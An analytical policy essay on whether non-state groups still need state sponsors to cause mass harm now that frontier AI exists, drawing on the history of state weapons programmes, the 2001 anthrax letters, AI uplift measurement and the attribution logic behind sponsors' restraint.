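# Do non-state actors need state sponsorship to misuse frontier AI for mass harm?

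## The question and what a state sponsor can supply

Governments have armed, paid, trained and sheltered violent groups in other countries for decades. Iran helped to found Hizballah in Lebanon, Pakistan has backed groups that fight India in Kashmir, and Libya under Muammar Qaddafi worked with the Provisional Irish Republican Army. Officials who feared a terrorist attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons often expected a state to be involved, since states owned the laboratories and employed the specialists. General-purpose AI models have made that expectation less certain, because anyone with a phone can now ask one for technical explanations, working software or advice on why an experiment went wrong. Does a group that wants to use such a model to kill or destroy on a very large scale still need a government's support?

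The answer determines who has to protect the public. Governments can deter one another by threatening capital cities and economies, so if armed groups need a state's support to do mass harm, deterring a few governments contains much of the danger. If AI can replace that support, deterring governments will not contain much of the danger, and the burden moves to AI developers, firms that sell sensitive materials, and the police.

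Misjudging whether non-state actors need state sponsors has had deadly consequences before. The journalist Peter Bergen recalls in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, that before September 2001 senior Bush administration officials focused so heavily on states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda. Afterwards they feared that Saddam Hussein would give al-Qaeda weapons of mass destruction, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Iraq had no such weapons. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

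Specialists disagree about what AI changes. Bergen expects that terrorists "will likely be able to create pathogens" in ways that earlier militants could not. Part of his case is that the warnings come from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians, but their concern doesn't establish what a group can do. The terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), expect change that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They grant that AI may let small groups do what once took larger organisations, but they think the need for practical skill, materials and organisation will still hold most of them back. Much of this dispute depends on which kinds of help a model can replace, so it is useful to separate the kinds of support a state sponsor can supply before asking whether AI can replace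 them.

### Terms

A non-state actor is a group or person that is not part of a government and does not act on a government's orders. State sponsorship is a government's deliberate help to an armed group. In *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, Byman (2005) distinguished active from passive sponsors. An active sponsor decides to assist a group, often with arms, money, training or sanctuary. A passive sponsor gives nothing but knowingly lets the group raise money, recruit or take refuge in its territory, as Canada did when the Tamil Tigers collected funds there.

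Byman (2008), in *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, distinguished three degrees of active help: control, coordination and contact. Syria created and ran the Palestinian group al-Sa'iqa, so the group hardly counts as a non-state actor. Iran coordinates closely with Hizballah, which has its own agenda. States merely stay in contact with many other groups.

Passive sponsorship is harder to define. Byman's 2005 definition excludes governments that try to suppress a group and fail, while his 2008 paper lists incapacity as one type of passive support. The narrower definition suits a question about deterrence, because threatening to punish a government achieves little if it already wants the group gone. A group that a government tolerates can still be independent, in the sense that no state supplies it with weapons or weapons expertise.

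Official lists do not settle who sponsors whom. In 2008 the US State Department listed Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria as state sponsors of terrorism. By Byman's account, Cuba and North Korea had sponsored almost no terrorism in recent years, while Pakistan, which had, was not listed. In *Understanding, and Misunderstanding, State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, Byman (2022) still found the list "dated, politicized, analytically muddy". Establishing sponsorship therefore requires examining what each group actually received from a state.

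Frontier AI means the most capable general models available at a given time. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, has much the same definition. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generation models on a single sharing site in May 2026 and judged the newest of them probably not far behind the large companies' models.

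Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they already have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

Here HAI is how well people perform with the model and H is how well they perform with ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means no gain and a ratio of 5 means a fivefold gain. Where people could do nothing unaided, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning flag for a new capability. A group whose chance of success rises from one in a thousand to five in a thousand has an uplift of 5, but it will still almost certainly fail. A group helped by a state's engineers starts from a higher H, so the same model adds less to it than to a group working alone.

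Mass harm means deaths or damage far beyond what guns, vehicles and ordinary explosives usually cause in one attack. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses a similar concept, "catastrophic risk", which a frontier model poses if it could foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The figure of 50 is low as a general measure of mass harm, since a gunman in Orlando killed 49 people in 2016 and wounded dozens more. The statute also incorporates the idea of uplift by excluding information that the public can already get in substantially similar form elsewhere.

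### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

People who argue about sponsorship often shift between three claims. The first is that a sponsor is necessary, so no group can do mass harm without a state. The second is that a sponsor is sufficient, so a group with state backing can do mass harm. The third and weakest is that a sponsor helps, by making success more likely or quicker.

A single group that caused mass harm without state support would disprove the claim that sponsorship is necessary, at least for the type of weapon it used. The claim that sponsorship is sufficient is false if a state arms a group generously but withholds its most destructive weapons, or if a group receives everything it asks for and still fails. The claim that sponsors help is compatible with both kinds of counterexample, so it is safe but rather uninformative until someone specifies how much they help and with what.

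American policy around 2001 shows how damaging the slide can be. Officials who discounted al-Qaeda because it was not a state were close to treating sponsorship as necessary. Those who later feared Iraq came close to assuming that sponsorship was sufficient, as though a hostile government with weapons was bound to make a deal with a willing group that had a grievance.

The same confusion arises about AI. A model might be neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack and still save the attackers a year. Evidence that a group got useful answers from a chatbot therefore supports the claim that AI helps, but doesn't show whether AI could have replaced a sponsor. The difference matters in a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, with what resources and by what general route.

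### Five things a sponsor can supply

Byman sorts sponsors' support into categories such as weapons, money, training and safe haven. Comparing sponsors with AI requires a slightly different division, between support that can be conveyed in text and support that cannot.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and pass on, such as the contents of a training manual or an intelligence file on when border guards change shift. Models are strongest at providing this kind of knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such information is already online, but models let novices find what is relevant and adapt it to their own situation faster than internet searches do.

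Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and by working beside experts. A learner driver can memorise the handbook and still stall at the first junction, and an instructor will fix that sooner than rereading will. Sponsors pass on skill through camps and advisers, and Byman considers the training that Iran gave Hizballah a classic case. In biology, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. The history of state weapons programmes is a harder test of that view. How much of this skill an AI model can convey is contested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits AI with some kinds of tacit knowledge and cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, since superseded, beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.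 Troubleshooting is a large part of skill, but somebody still has to carry out the procedure by hand.

Materials and equipment are the most visible form of support. Cook, Klein and Molas recount in *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (2024) that Iran gave attack drones to three armed groups in Iraq in 2022, and the United Nations reported at least seven similar cases in 2023. A chatbot cannot supply such equipment. Money is partly material support because it buys equipment, though groups can also raise it without a state. Byman observed in 2008 that terrorists often fund themselves and that small arms had become easy to buy, and he concluded that passive toleration by states was becoming more important. AI may also make groups less dependent on state money, since Byman and Subrahmanian expect it to strengthen terrorist finance, mainly through fraud.

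A safe haven is a place where a group can work for long periods without a raid. Byman suspects that this protection matters more to a group than any added capability. Israel fought Hizballah for over two decades, yet it struggled to recruit sources and act quickly in southern Lebanon, where it lacked day-to-day control. In the West Bank, where it had that control, it built an impressive intelligence network. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that long experimentation exposes a group to surveillance and that mistakes can give away whole networks. In a safe haven, a group attempting something new can fail repeatedly and start again, even after accidents that might bring the police elsewhere.

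Restraint consists of the limits that a sponsor sets on what a group receives and does. It is the only item on the list that no group asks for. Sponsors usually fear retaliation if investigators trace an attack back to them (attribution). According to the summary in Brookings' *How To Win the War Against Terrorism* (2005), Byman concluded from this in a talk that year that taking away a group's sponsor may make the group deadlier.

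Sponsors vary in how tightly they control the groups they support. Byman found that regimes driven by ideology set fewer limits than those driven by strategy. The Taliban let al-Qaeda escalate its attacks on the United States and stood by it after September 2001, despite a credible American threat to overthrow them. *Understanding State Sponsorship of Militant Groups* (2011) models sponsorship as a gamble in which a state may strengthen a group so much that it loses control of it. Something similar but milder happened to Syria, which tolerated the jihadists of Fatah al-Islam and tried to steer them until they broke with its Palestinian client in 2006. Whether fear of retaliation has kept the worst weapons out of proxies' hands is a historical question.

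A state sponsor adds to what a group can do by supplying explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge, equipment and a haven, but it also restrains the group for fear of being bombed in return. A sponsored group may therefore be less dangerous than its arsenal suggests. AI could never be a like-for-like substitute for a state, because a group that turned to a model might get part of the help without that restraint. A company that runs its own model can impose some restraint by refusing requests and closing accounts, but it cannot do this to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

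### Testing a case

Three questions put any group, with or without AI, on the same footing:

1. What was the group missing?
2. Would a state have supplied it?
3. Does AI supply it?

A state sponsor still matters to a militia that lacks long-range drones, because a state can supply them, as Iran has, and an AI model does not. If the militia lacked only a translator for its manuals, AI would replace the sponsor in that respect, because it can now do the translation that a state would have provided.

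The worrying case is one in which a model provides something the group lacked and every plausible sponsor would have withheld. The middle question is therefore what a state would have done, which is often much less than it could have done. Where neither a state nor AI supplies what was missing, the obstacle probably lies in the group's own discipline, leadership or interest in the weapon.

Only a handful of groups have seriously sought weapons of mass harm. There are even fewer documented cases of armed groups using AI for more than propaganda, and they are very recent. One involves a weapons cell in Yemen that used Anthropic's model Claude. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a sweeping claim, but there are too few cases to estimate a rate, such as the share of groups that would succeed with a given kind of help. It is also impossible to cleanly isolate a cause, because a group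 that failed was usually missing several things at once. The answer to the middle question for a group that had no sponsor can only be inferred from how states treated other groups.

The record of past attempts is also skewed. Efforts that failed quietly go unrecorded, so the known cases probably overstate how far a typical attempt gets. Efforts still under way are also missing, which biases the record in the opposite direction, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger. Byman and Subrahmanian note that most terrorist organisations have shown little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks, so the scarcity of such attacks may reflect a lack of desire as much as a lack of means. If some groups held back only because the work looked hopeless, AI could change their minds, and past cases would give no warning of it.

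Secrecy especially distorts the evidence on sponsors. States work through armed groups largely because they can deny it afterwards, and accusers can be just as unreliable. Byman found that most people who alleged Saudi payments to al-Qaeda offered almost no specifics. AI companies can report only the misuse they see on their own systems, so public counts probably miss groups that run downloaded models. Governments often classify what they know, especially about other states' use of AI. Experiments with volunteers provide some of the missing evidence, but weapons treaties and security laws push researchers towards harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The volunteers also have no sponsor and don't have to avoid the police.

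## State weapons programmes and the 2001 anthrax letters

The results of states' own weapons programmes offer one way to estimate how much a state could help an armed group. These programmes had money, laboratories, decades to work and little to fear from the police. A sponsor can only provide what it has, so anything that slowed these programmes would probably also slow the groups it sponsored.

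### Copying the bomb

The best-known argument that written instructions are not enough to build a weapon comes from research on nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used the historical record and weapons designers' recollections to conclude that much of the necessary skill exists only in people. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would to some extent have to reinvent nuclear weapons.

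The physicists of the Manhattan Project had expected designing the bomb to be much simpler than it was. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount, in a newspaper summary of their argument titled *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

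Soviet and British efforts to copy the first American atomic bomb were close to an experiment in how much a description of a weapon helps in building one. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. The Soviet designers who set out to copy it included some of Europe's best physicists and had Stalin's full backing, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project to copy the bomb, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original.

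The comparison is imperfect. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by the war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, and that could explain much of the delay. Soviet scientists also had to check the stolen design before they could rely on it, and ended up redoing the calculations they had hoped to skip.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Michael Aaron Dennis in the CIA's journal, describes a better case from the United States. In 1952 the country decided to set up a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, whose designers had access to all the explicit knowledge at Los Alamos. Their first two tests fizzled, and one did not even bring down the tower that held the device. Both laboratories belonged to the same rich country, so inexperience is a likelier explanation here, although the newcomers also made the task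 harder by trying unfamiliar designs.

Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. This matters for armed groups because they do not need a weapon that meets an air force's requirements.

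### The Soviet and Iraqi biological programmes

Access to materials is a much weaker barrier for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because the starting materials and equipment mostly have civilian uses. Analysts used to judging nuclear programmes by their purchases therefore tended to assume that biological weapons would be easy. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that they were focused on the wrong obstacle, because a programme that had gathered information and expertise could still fail if it organised its work or managed its people badly. She developed the argument in a 2014 book of the same name.

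The Soviet and Iraqi programmes are useful to compare because they differed so much in size. Amy Smithson, a weapons specialist who visited 16 Soviet facilities and interviewed more than a hundred of their scientists, compared the two in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025). The table's totals for duration and money come from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book.

| | Soviet Union | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
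| Duration | About 60 years; modern programme from 1971 | About 20 years; restarted in 1983 |
| Staff | About 65,000 | About 500 (Smithson) or 100 (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley) |
| Money | An estimated $35 billion | Over $80 million in the last five years |
| Result | Working weapons using several long-known agents; disputed success with newer ones | 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads by January 1991, probably ineffective |

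Smithson estimated her figure for Iraq from a United Nations document and interviews with UN inspectors. It covers everyone in research, production and delivery, so the lower figure may cover a narrower group.

Sources disagree more seriously about what the Soviet Union achieved. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says its attempt to engineer new agents, the programme's main aim in its last two decades, never got beyond exploration. Smithson considers the same science cutting-edge, but she relies heavily on scientists who left for the West and had some reason to make their old work sound impressive. Russia declared in 1992 that the programme had achieved nothing of military significance, but it had an even clearer reason to play the work down. On either account, the effort took tens of thousands of people, including the country's best graduates.

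Skills were slow to transfer even between Soviet institutes. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described one institute passing a weapon to another for production. The second institute received a sample and about 400 pages of documents but failed for two years to produce the weapon. It then asked the original developers to come and help. With them on site, the work took three more years and resulted in a different product from the original.

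Vector, a new institute, recruited leading virologists from a nearby university and spent its first five years learning weapons work with teachers from an older facility. American veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

Kathleen Vogel, who worked with her on those interviews, found something similar in civilian science. Vogel studied a New York laboratory that had synthesised a virus in the early 2000s, largely from published information and commercial supplies. The work depended on a manual task that students learn in ordinary courses, but some people in the laboratory did it much better than others. A visiting researcher from Belgium spent about a year there mastering it, then went home and couldn't repeat it. Outsiders had wrongly taken the synthesis as proof that anybody could do it. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet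 Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a Soviet production site in Kazakhstan, likewise concluded that money, recipes and equipment were not enough to produce a weapon without the experience of the people who had worked there.

Some of this evidence depends on how the interviewer asks. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked Russian and American veterans whether a terrorist group could make such a weapon, they first said it would be easy. After she took them through the work stage by stage, they decided it would not be. They may have overlooked their own skill at first, as the theory predicts, or a persistent interviewer may have swayed them. The five-year and two-year delays are harder to dismiss.

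### Why the programmes struggled

Secrecy did much to hold back the Soviet weapons programme. Smithson describes four levels of clearance. Newcomers were told not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, and few people ever learned the full scope of the work even at their own institute. The system worked in the sense that no senior insider defected until 1989. But scientists who were stuck often were not allowed to ask colleagues elsewhere for help and did not know that one of them had already solved the problem.

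Fear made matters worse in both countries, because people who expected punishment for failure faked results to please their superiors. Iraq had recruited top graduates in the 1970s with offers of study and travel abroad, but by the mid-1980s loyalty to the ruling Ba'ath party counted for more than skill. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, picked the agents and delivery systems himself and ordered a crash programme in 1990. Ambitious scientists pitched pet projects to officials who may not have understood them. The UN inspectors who later uncovered one of these projects could see no military purpose in it.

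Democracies could also manage biological weapons programmes badly. The United States spent about $700 million over 27 years on a small biological arsenal, and around a dozen agencies were involved in the decisions. In an ISSF roundtable on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, scholars blamed poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority.

The more successful efforts had continuity and capable leaders. Dennis calls the appointment of General Leslie Groves to run the Manhattan Project inspired, because Groves had just built the Pentagon and knew how to manage a huge project. Vector had teachers who had done the work before and the political backing to spend five years learning from them.

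Judging by this history, an armed group would probably gain little from being given blueprints and equipment. According to press reports, China gave Pakistan bomb plans and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but Dennis judges that this hardly sped up the Pakistani programme. In Iraq and Libya, nuclear equipment from abroad stayed in its delivery crates because nobody there knew how to use it. Both were governments with an army and a budget, and a militia would have even fewer people who could use such equipment.

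Experienced people who stay for years are far more useful. A sponsor would have to send specialists, house them safely and find recruits who could learn from them. This is close to running a programme for the group, and it would be very hard to deny afterwards.

### The 2001 letters

Expertise developed by a state can also leave its control without any government deciding to share it. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax reached American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters included the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great". The Bush White House thought they showed that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction, and Vice President Dick Cheney began travelling with a biohazard suit.

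The FBI eventually concluded instead that Bruce Ivins, a US government researcher with access to highly secure laboratories, was solely responsible for the letters, as Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel.

No court tested that finding. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010. The FBI had asked the US National Academies to review its laboratory work, and in 2011 their committee reported that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. The evidence was consistent with the anthrax coming from a flask in Ivins's keeping, but the committee thought the Justice Department had overstated the strength of that link. It took no view on his guilt and did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, such as his hours alone in the laboratory at night.

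How much this doubt matters depends on which part of the FBI's account is wrong. If investigators traced the anthrax to the right flask but accused the wrong man, the sender was probably still someone with access to a government programme, and the case supports much the same conclusion. If the flask was wrong, the sender could have come from inside or outside such a programme, and the letters are weak evidence about sponsorship either way. The circumstantial evidence makes the FBI's account the most plausible one available, but it is not secure enough to support an argument by itself.

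If the FBI was right, one person without a sponsor used the training, materials and workplace that a state had provided for defensive research. He already had the technical means, so neither a foreign government nor an AI model would have helped him much. He also had no sponsor to restrain him, and there was nobody abroad for Washington to threaten. An insider can thus use a state's resources without its sponsorship, and a policy of deterring hostile governments does not address that risk.

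The anthrax letters killed five people, which is far short of mass harm, so they do not disprove the claim that mass harm requires a state. Bergen points out that the Orlando gunman, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed about ten times as many people as the letters sent by one of the country's leading anthrax specialists. The comparison may understate what the sender could have done, because the sender told readers of some letters to take penicillin, which suggests the aim was not to kill as many people as possible.

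Insiders with both the skill and the desire to kill seem to be very rare. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), yet the 2001 letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

Governments have worried at least as much that insiders would sell their skills. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States and its allies tried to prevent this by paying former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley first thought the policy sensible, but later decided it was a mistake at some sites because it kept whole teams together and so preserved knowledge that no single member had.

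Some states did seek Soviet weapons equipment and expertise. In 1995 Iraq negotiated with a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme's civilian front, to buy large-scale equipment, but Russia did not grant an export licence. Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor for its nuclear work. A state could put a hired expert to work alongside its own engineers, whereas a non-state group that hired the same person would get only that person's part of what a team had known.

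### Whether the barrier is wearing away

All of these programmes are decades old, and critics of the tacit-knowledge argument say that the necessary skills are becoming less scarce. Their best example comes from Dennis, who thinks tacit knowledge is important. When PCR, a standard method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and learn to operate it. Manufacturers also sell kits or services for much other routine work, and beginners can watch experts on video for free.

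Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that new tools also bring new problems. Scientists who use commercial kits constantly ask one another for help, she says, and a colleague's fix often fails in another laboratory. MacKenzie and Spinardi heard something similar from bomb designers, who insisted that simulation software did not remove the need for judgement, even though theirs ran to as many as a million lines and used the world's most powerful computers.

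Both sides can be right about different skills. Companies automate what many customers want to do, so the skills that weapons work shares with ordinary biology have become easier and will keep getting easier. Vector's recruits already had those skills. They spent five years on techniques that civilian laboratories never use, and nobody sells kits for those techniques because they have no lawful market. Commercial progress therefore helps people reach the level where Vector's recruits started more than it helps them get beyond it.

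AI could change this, because a general model can acquire a skill even if there is no market for it. OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists at troubleshooting, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, suggested a possible reason to Transformer. He said people may call such knowledge tacit because nobody can keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. If he is right, a good part of what looked like craft was information that had never been in one place, and a model can hold it without those years of experience.

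*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition leaves open whether such knowledge could be written down. If it could, it is a much lower barrier than if it could not.

A story that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea involves both knowledge that can be put into words and skill that takes practice. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire quality so good that Western colleagues thought they were lying. Their method involved hanging the crystal from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of the physicists visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts that he greased the thread with oil from his own skin instead of the animal fat they had been using. A chatbot could explain that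 trick in a sentence, but the British team still needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results.

AI could in principle convey tips that experts never bothered to publish, the likely causes of a failure and the reasons behind a design choice. If the user can send a photograph, it might also convey some of the judgement that experts exercise by eye. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted this last point, but she was speaking when ChatGPT was new and notorious for inventing quotations, and her doubt looks weaker now. A model might also make each practice attempt more instructive by commenting on it, but it would have no information about the user's room and supplies beyond what the user notices and reports. A beginner often doesn't know what is worth reporting and would struggle to spot a wrong answer, whereas the Soviet physicists could check what Fuchs had given them.

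AI might help secret weapons programmes most with combining knowledge from different disciplines, which has little to do with laboratory technique. Past programmes suffered because their members could not consult one another and no single person knew enough of the relevant disciplines. One model covers many disciplines, and members can question it without letting another colleague into the secret, although a company that hosts the model may see their questions. A smaller team could then do more, and fewer people might talk. The team would still need a leader who wanted to hear bad news, which Saddam Hussein's scientists did not have.

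These gains would be largest for people who already have laboratory skills and access to a laboratory. Novices gained little in one trial with mid-2025 models, and most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virology researcher, than about beginners. Such a person mainly lacks knowledge of neighbouring fields. A lone insider would once have needed colleagues for that knowledge, but a model is well suited to provide it.

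## Why states that arm groups hold back their worst weapons

States have given the armed groups they sponsor rifles, explosives and, more recently, ballistic missiles, but the public record appears to contain no confirmed case of a state giving such a group a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. This is striking because several sponsors had these weapons and shared enemies with the groups they armed. Secret transfers can't be ruled out, since a weapon that a group received and never used might have left no trace.

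### What Libya and Iran handed over

Libya was unusually generous to the Provisional IRA. Between 1985 and 1987, Muammar Qaddafi's government sent it several shiploads of rifles, heavy machine guns, Semtex plastic explosive and some surface-to-air missiles. French authorities stopped the last ship, the Eksund, with well over 100 tonnes of arms aboard. Libya was also building up a chemical weapons programme in the 1980s, but there is no public evidence that the IRA received anything from it. In 1992, under pressure over the Lockerbie bombing, Libya gave British officials information about its dealings with the group.

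Iran's support for Hizballah started small. In 2004 Hizballah became the first non-state group known to have flown a drone for military purposes, on a short surveillance flight into Israel. The following spring, a Lebanese businessman told American diplomats that Iran had given Hizballah three drones, according to *Beyond the Axis*, a 2026 Century Foundation study of Iran and its allies. He said one still worked, one had crashed, and one had broken down and needed an Iranian technician because nobody in Hizballah could repair it.

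In 2004 the Houthis, who now control Yemen's capital and much of its north, were fighting the Yemeni government with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. By 2024 they had launched more than a thousand drones and missiles at ships and at Israel, and they repaired their own drones. In its 2024 *Final report*, the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen traced much of this change to weapons, training and money that Iran, Hizballah and Iraqi armed groups supplied on a scale it called unprecedented. The panel judged that the Houthis could not develop and produce most of the weapons they had paraded in September 2023 without outside help. Its list of those weapons includes ballistic and cruise missiles, attack drones and sea mines, but nothing chemical, biological or nuclear.

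The panel's 2025 report is weaker on arms because the UN had not yet appointed its arms expert, but it records that the Yemeni government seized 750 tons of illicit weapons and equipment in June 2025. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, inspected some of the seized parts and found that some missiles had arrived as kits, with labels showing which part belonged to which missile. The labels used Iranian names for the missiles rather than the Houthis' own. Iran was supplying designs and organisation as much as hardware. The National's *Houthis expanding weapons cache with drones and missiles from Iran* (2026) reports that only 5% of the 800 components the investigators documented came from Iran, and the rest came from 16 other countries and territories.

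Byman wrote in *Iran, Terrorism, and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2008) that Iran had held chemical weapons for more than 15 years and had backed dozens of violent groups, yet had not given any of them these weapons. He expected this to continue because the groups did well enough with the weapons they had, Iran had grown more cautious about terrorism, and its leaders knew that a major escalation would bring American anger and international condemnation.

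Iran's caution about sharing conventional arms has not lasted. In the Jerusalem Post article *Houthis expand Red Sea threat with Iranian weapons, foreign tech*, an analyst at Conflict Armament Research said Iran had proved willing to share even some of its most advanced capabilities with the Houthis, including a medium-range ballistic missile. Anyone who relied only on Iran's caution in 2008 would have been badly wrong about missiles. But neither the UN panel's summaries nor press accounts of the arms researchers' findings mention an unconventional weapon. Iran seems to have treated unconventional weapons as a separate category rather than as the next step up from longer-range missiles.

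Iran still backs its allies in 2026, though under great strain. The United States and Israel went to war with it in February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel had already battered Hizballah. *'Axis of Resistance'* (Daragahi, 2026) cites a US State Department estimate that Iran spends more than $1 billion a year on its allied groups, although Iran publishes no figures. It also reports that Iran insisted on protecting Hizballah and the Houthis in several rounds of indirect talks with Washington. An American naval blockade will probably make it harder for the Houthis to get weapons. *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile production* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that the Council moved in November to cut off their supply of civilian parts and chemicals.

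### Would a secret nuclear handover stay secret?

The best-known explanation for sponsors' restraint comes from the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. Their 2013 paper, *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, responds to the fear that a hostile government might give terrorists a nuclear bomb, let them destroy an American city and escape the blame. That fear had helped to justify the invasion of Iraq.

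Lieber and Press argue that giving a group a nuclear bomb makes sense for a government only if it expects to stay anonymous. A government that did not care about retaliation could use the bomb itself and would not need to trust a group with it. They therefore ask how likely a sponsor is to stay anonymous.

Nobody has ever carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so they used a decade of conventional attacks from the Global Terrorism Database, a public catalogue of incidents. They counted how often investigators had identified the group responsible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2013), in *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains*, summarised the main results:

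| Attacks | Share traced to the perpetrators |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 deaths | 40% |
| More than 100 deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97% |

The 97% represents 36 of 37 attacks, Lieber and Press explain in *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a political science blog article. They think the rate rises with the death toll because governments try harder to find out who carried out the worst attacks. Most attributions, they say, come from phone intercepts, informants, tips from allies and ordinary police work. This is their reply to officials, who often worry that laboratories could not match a bomb's debris to the country that made the material. Press adds that the United States had firmly attributed the September 2001 attacks to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

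These percentages measure how often investigators identified the group. No comparable figure exists for tracing a group to its sponsor, so Lieber and Press reason by elimination. A government staking its survival on an attack would choose a professional group it had worked with for years. In their policy brief for the Belfer Center, they find it implausible that Pakistan would entrust a bomb to Hizballah, or Iran to the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba. Foreign intelligence can also easily spot a long partnership. Most groups have only one or two sponsors, and when Lieber and Press wrote, Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. Investigators would therefore start with a very short list of suspects.

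Their conclusion is that a secret handover would be as suicidal as a direct nuclear strike. The reasoning can be written as a simple condition. A sponsor gains from a secret transfer only if

B > p × C

Here B is what the attack is worth to the sponsor, p is the probability that the victim traces it back, and C is the harm the sponsor would suffer from retaliation. If retaliation would end the regime, a fairly low p is enough to make the attack a bad gamble.

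Thirty-seven attacks are a small sample, and if they are treated as a random draw, the true attribution rate could be as low as about 86%. Even at the 73% rate for very deadly attacks worldwide, a government that handed over a nuclear weapon would be taking a terrible risk with its own survival. The case against a handover therefore does not need near-certain attribution, although Lieber and Press rely heavily on the higher figure.

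### Theft, other weapons and bad judgement

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agreed that a deliberate handover was very unlikely, but thought this had always been fairly obvious. It was more worried about theft. The world then held about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, some of it poorly secured, particularly in Russia and Pakistan. Byman, in a paper for Brookings, also thought that a terrorist group was far more likely to get nuclear weapons through Pakistan than through Iran or North Korea, partly because of Pakistan's ties to jihadist groups.

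Armed groups cannot produce their own highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so they need a government's material, but they could steal it. Christine Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, raised the related possibility that the material might come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. Threats can still help, because a government that expects to be punished for a stolen bomb has a strong reason to guard its bombs well. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* therefore considers how to encourage better security as well as how to discourage deliberate transfers.

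A guilty government might also pretend that its bomb had been stolen. One reader of the blog article noted that Pakistan had suffered little American retribution, even though he thought part of its security apparatus had probably sheltered Osama bin Laden. Perhaps a state could blame a rogue commander. Press replied that an adviser who proposed this plan to Iran's supreme leader would be hanged, because no sane ruler would stake his regime on his enemies' fairness after a nuclear attack. This argument is persuasive about a planned deception, but it does not address a faction that really does act alone. Press acknowledged that a rogue commander could get a bomb if a regime collapsed.

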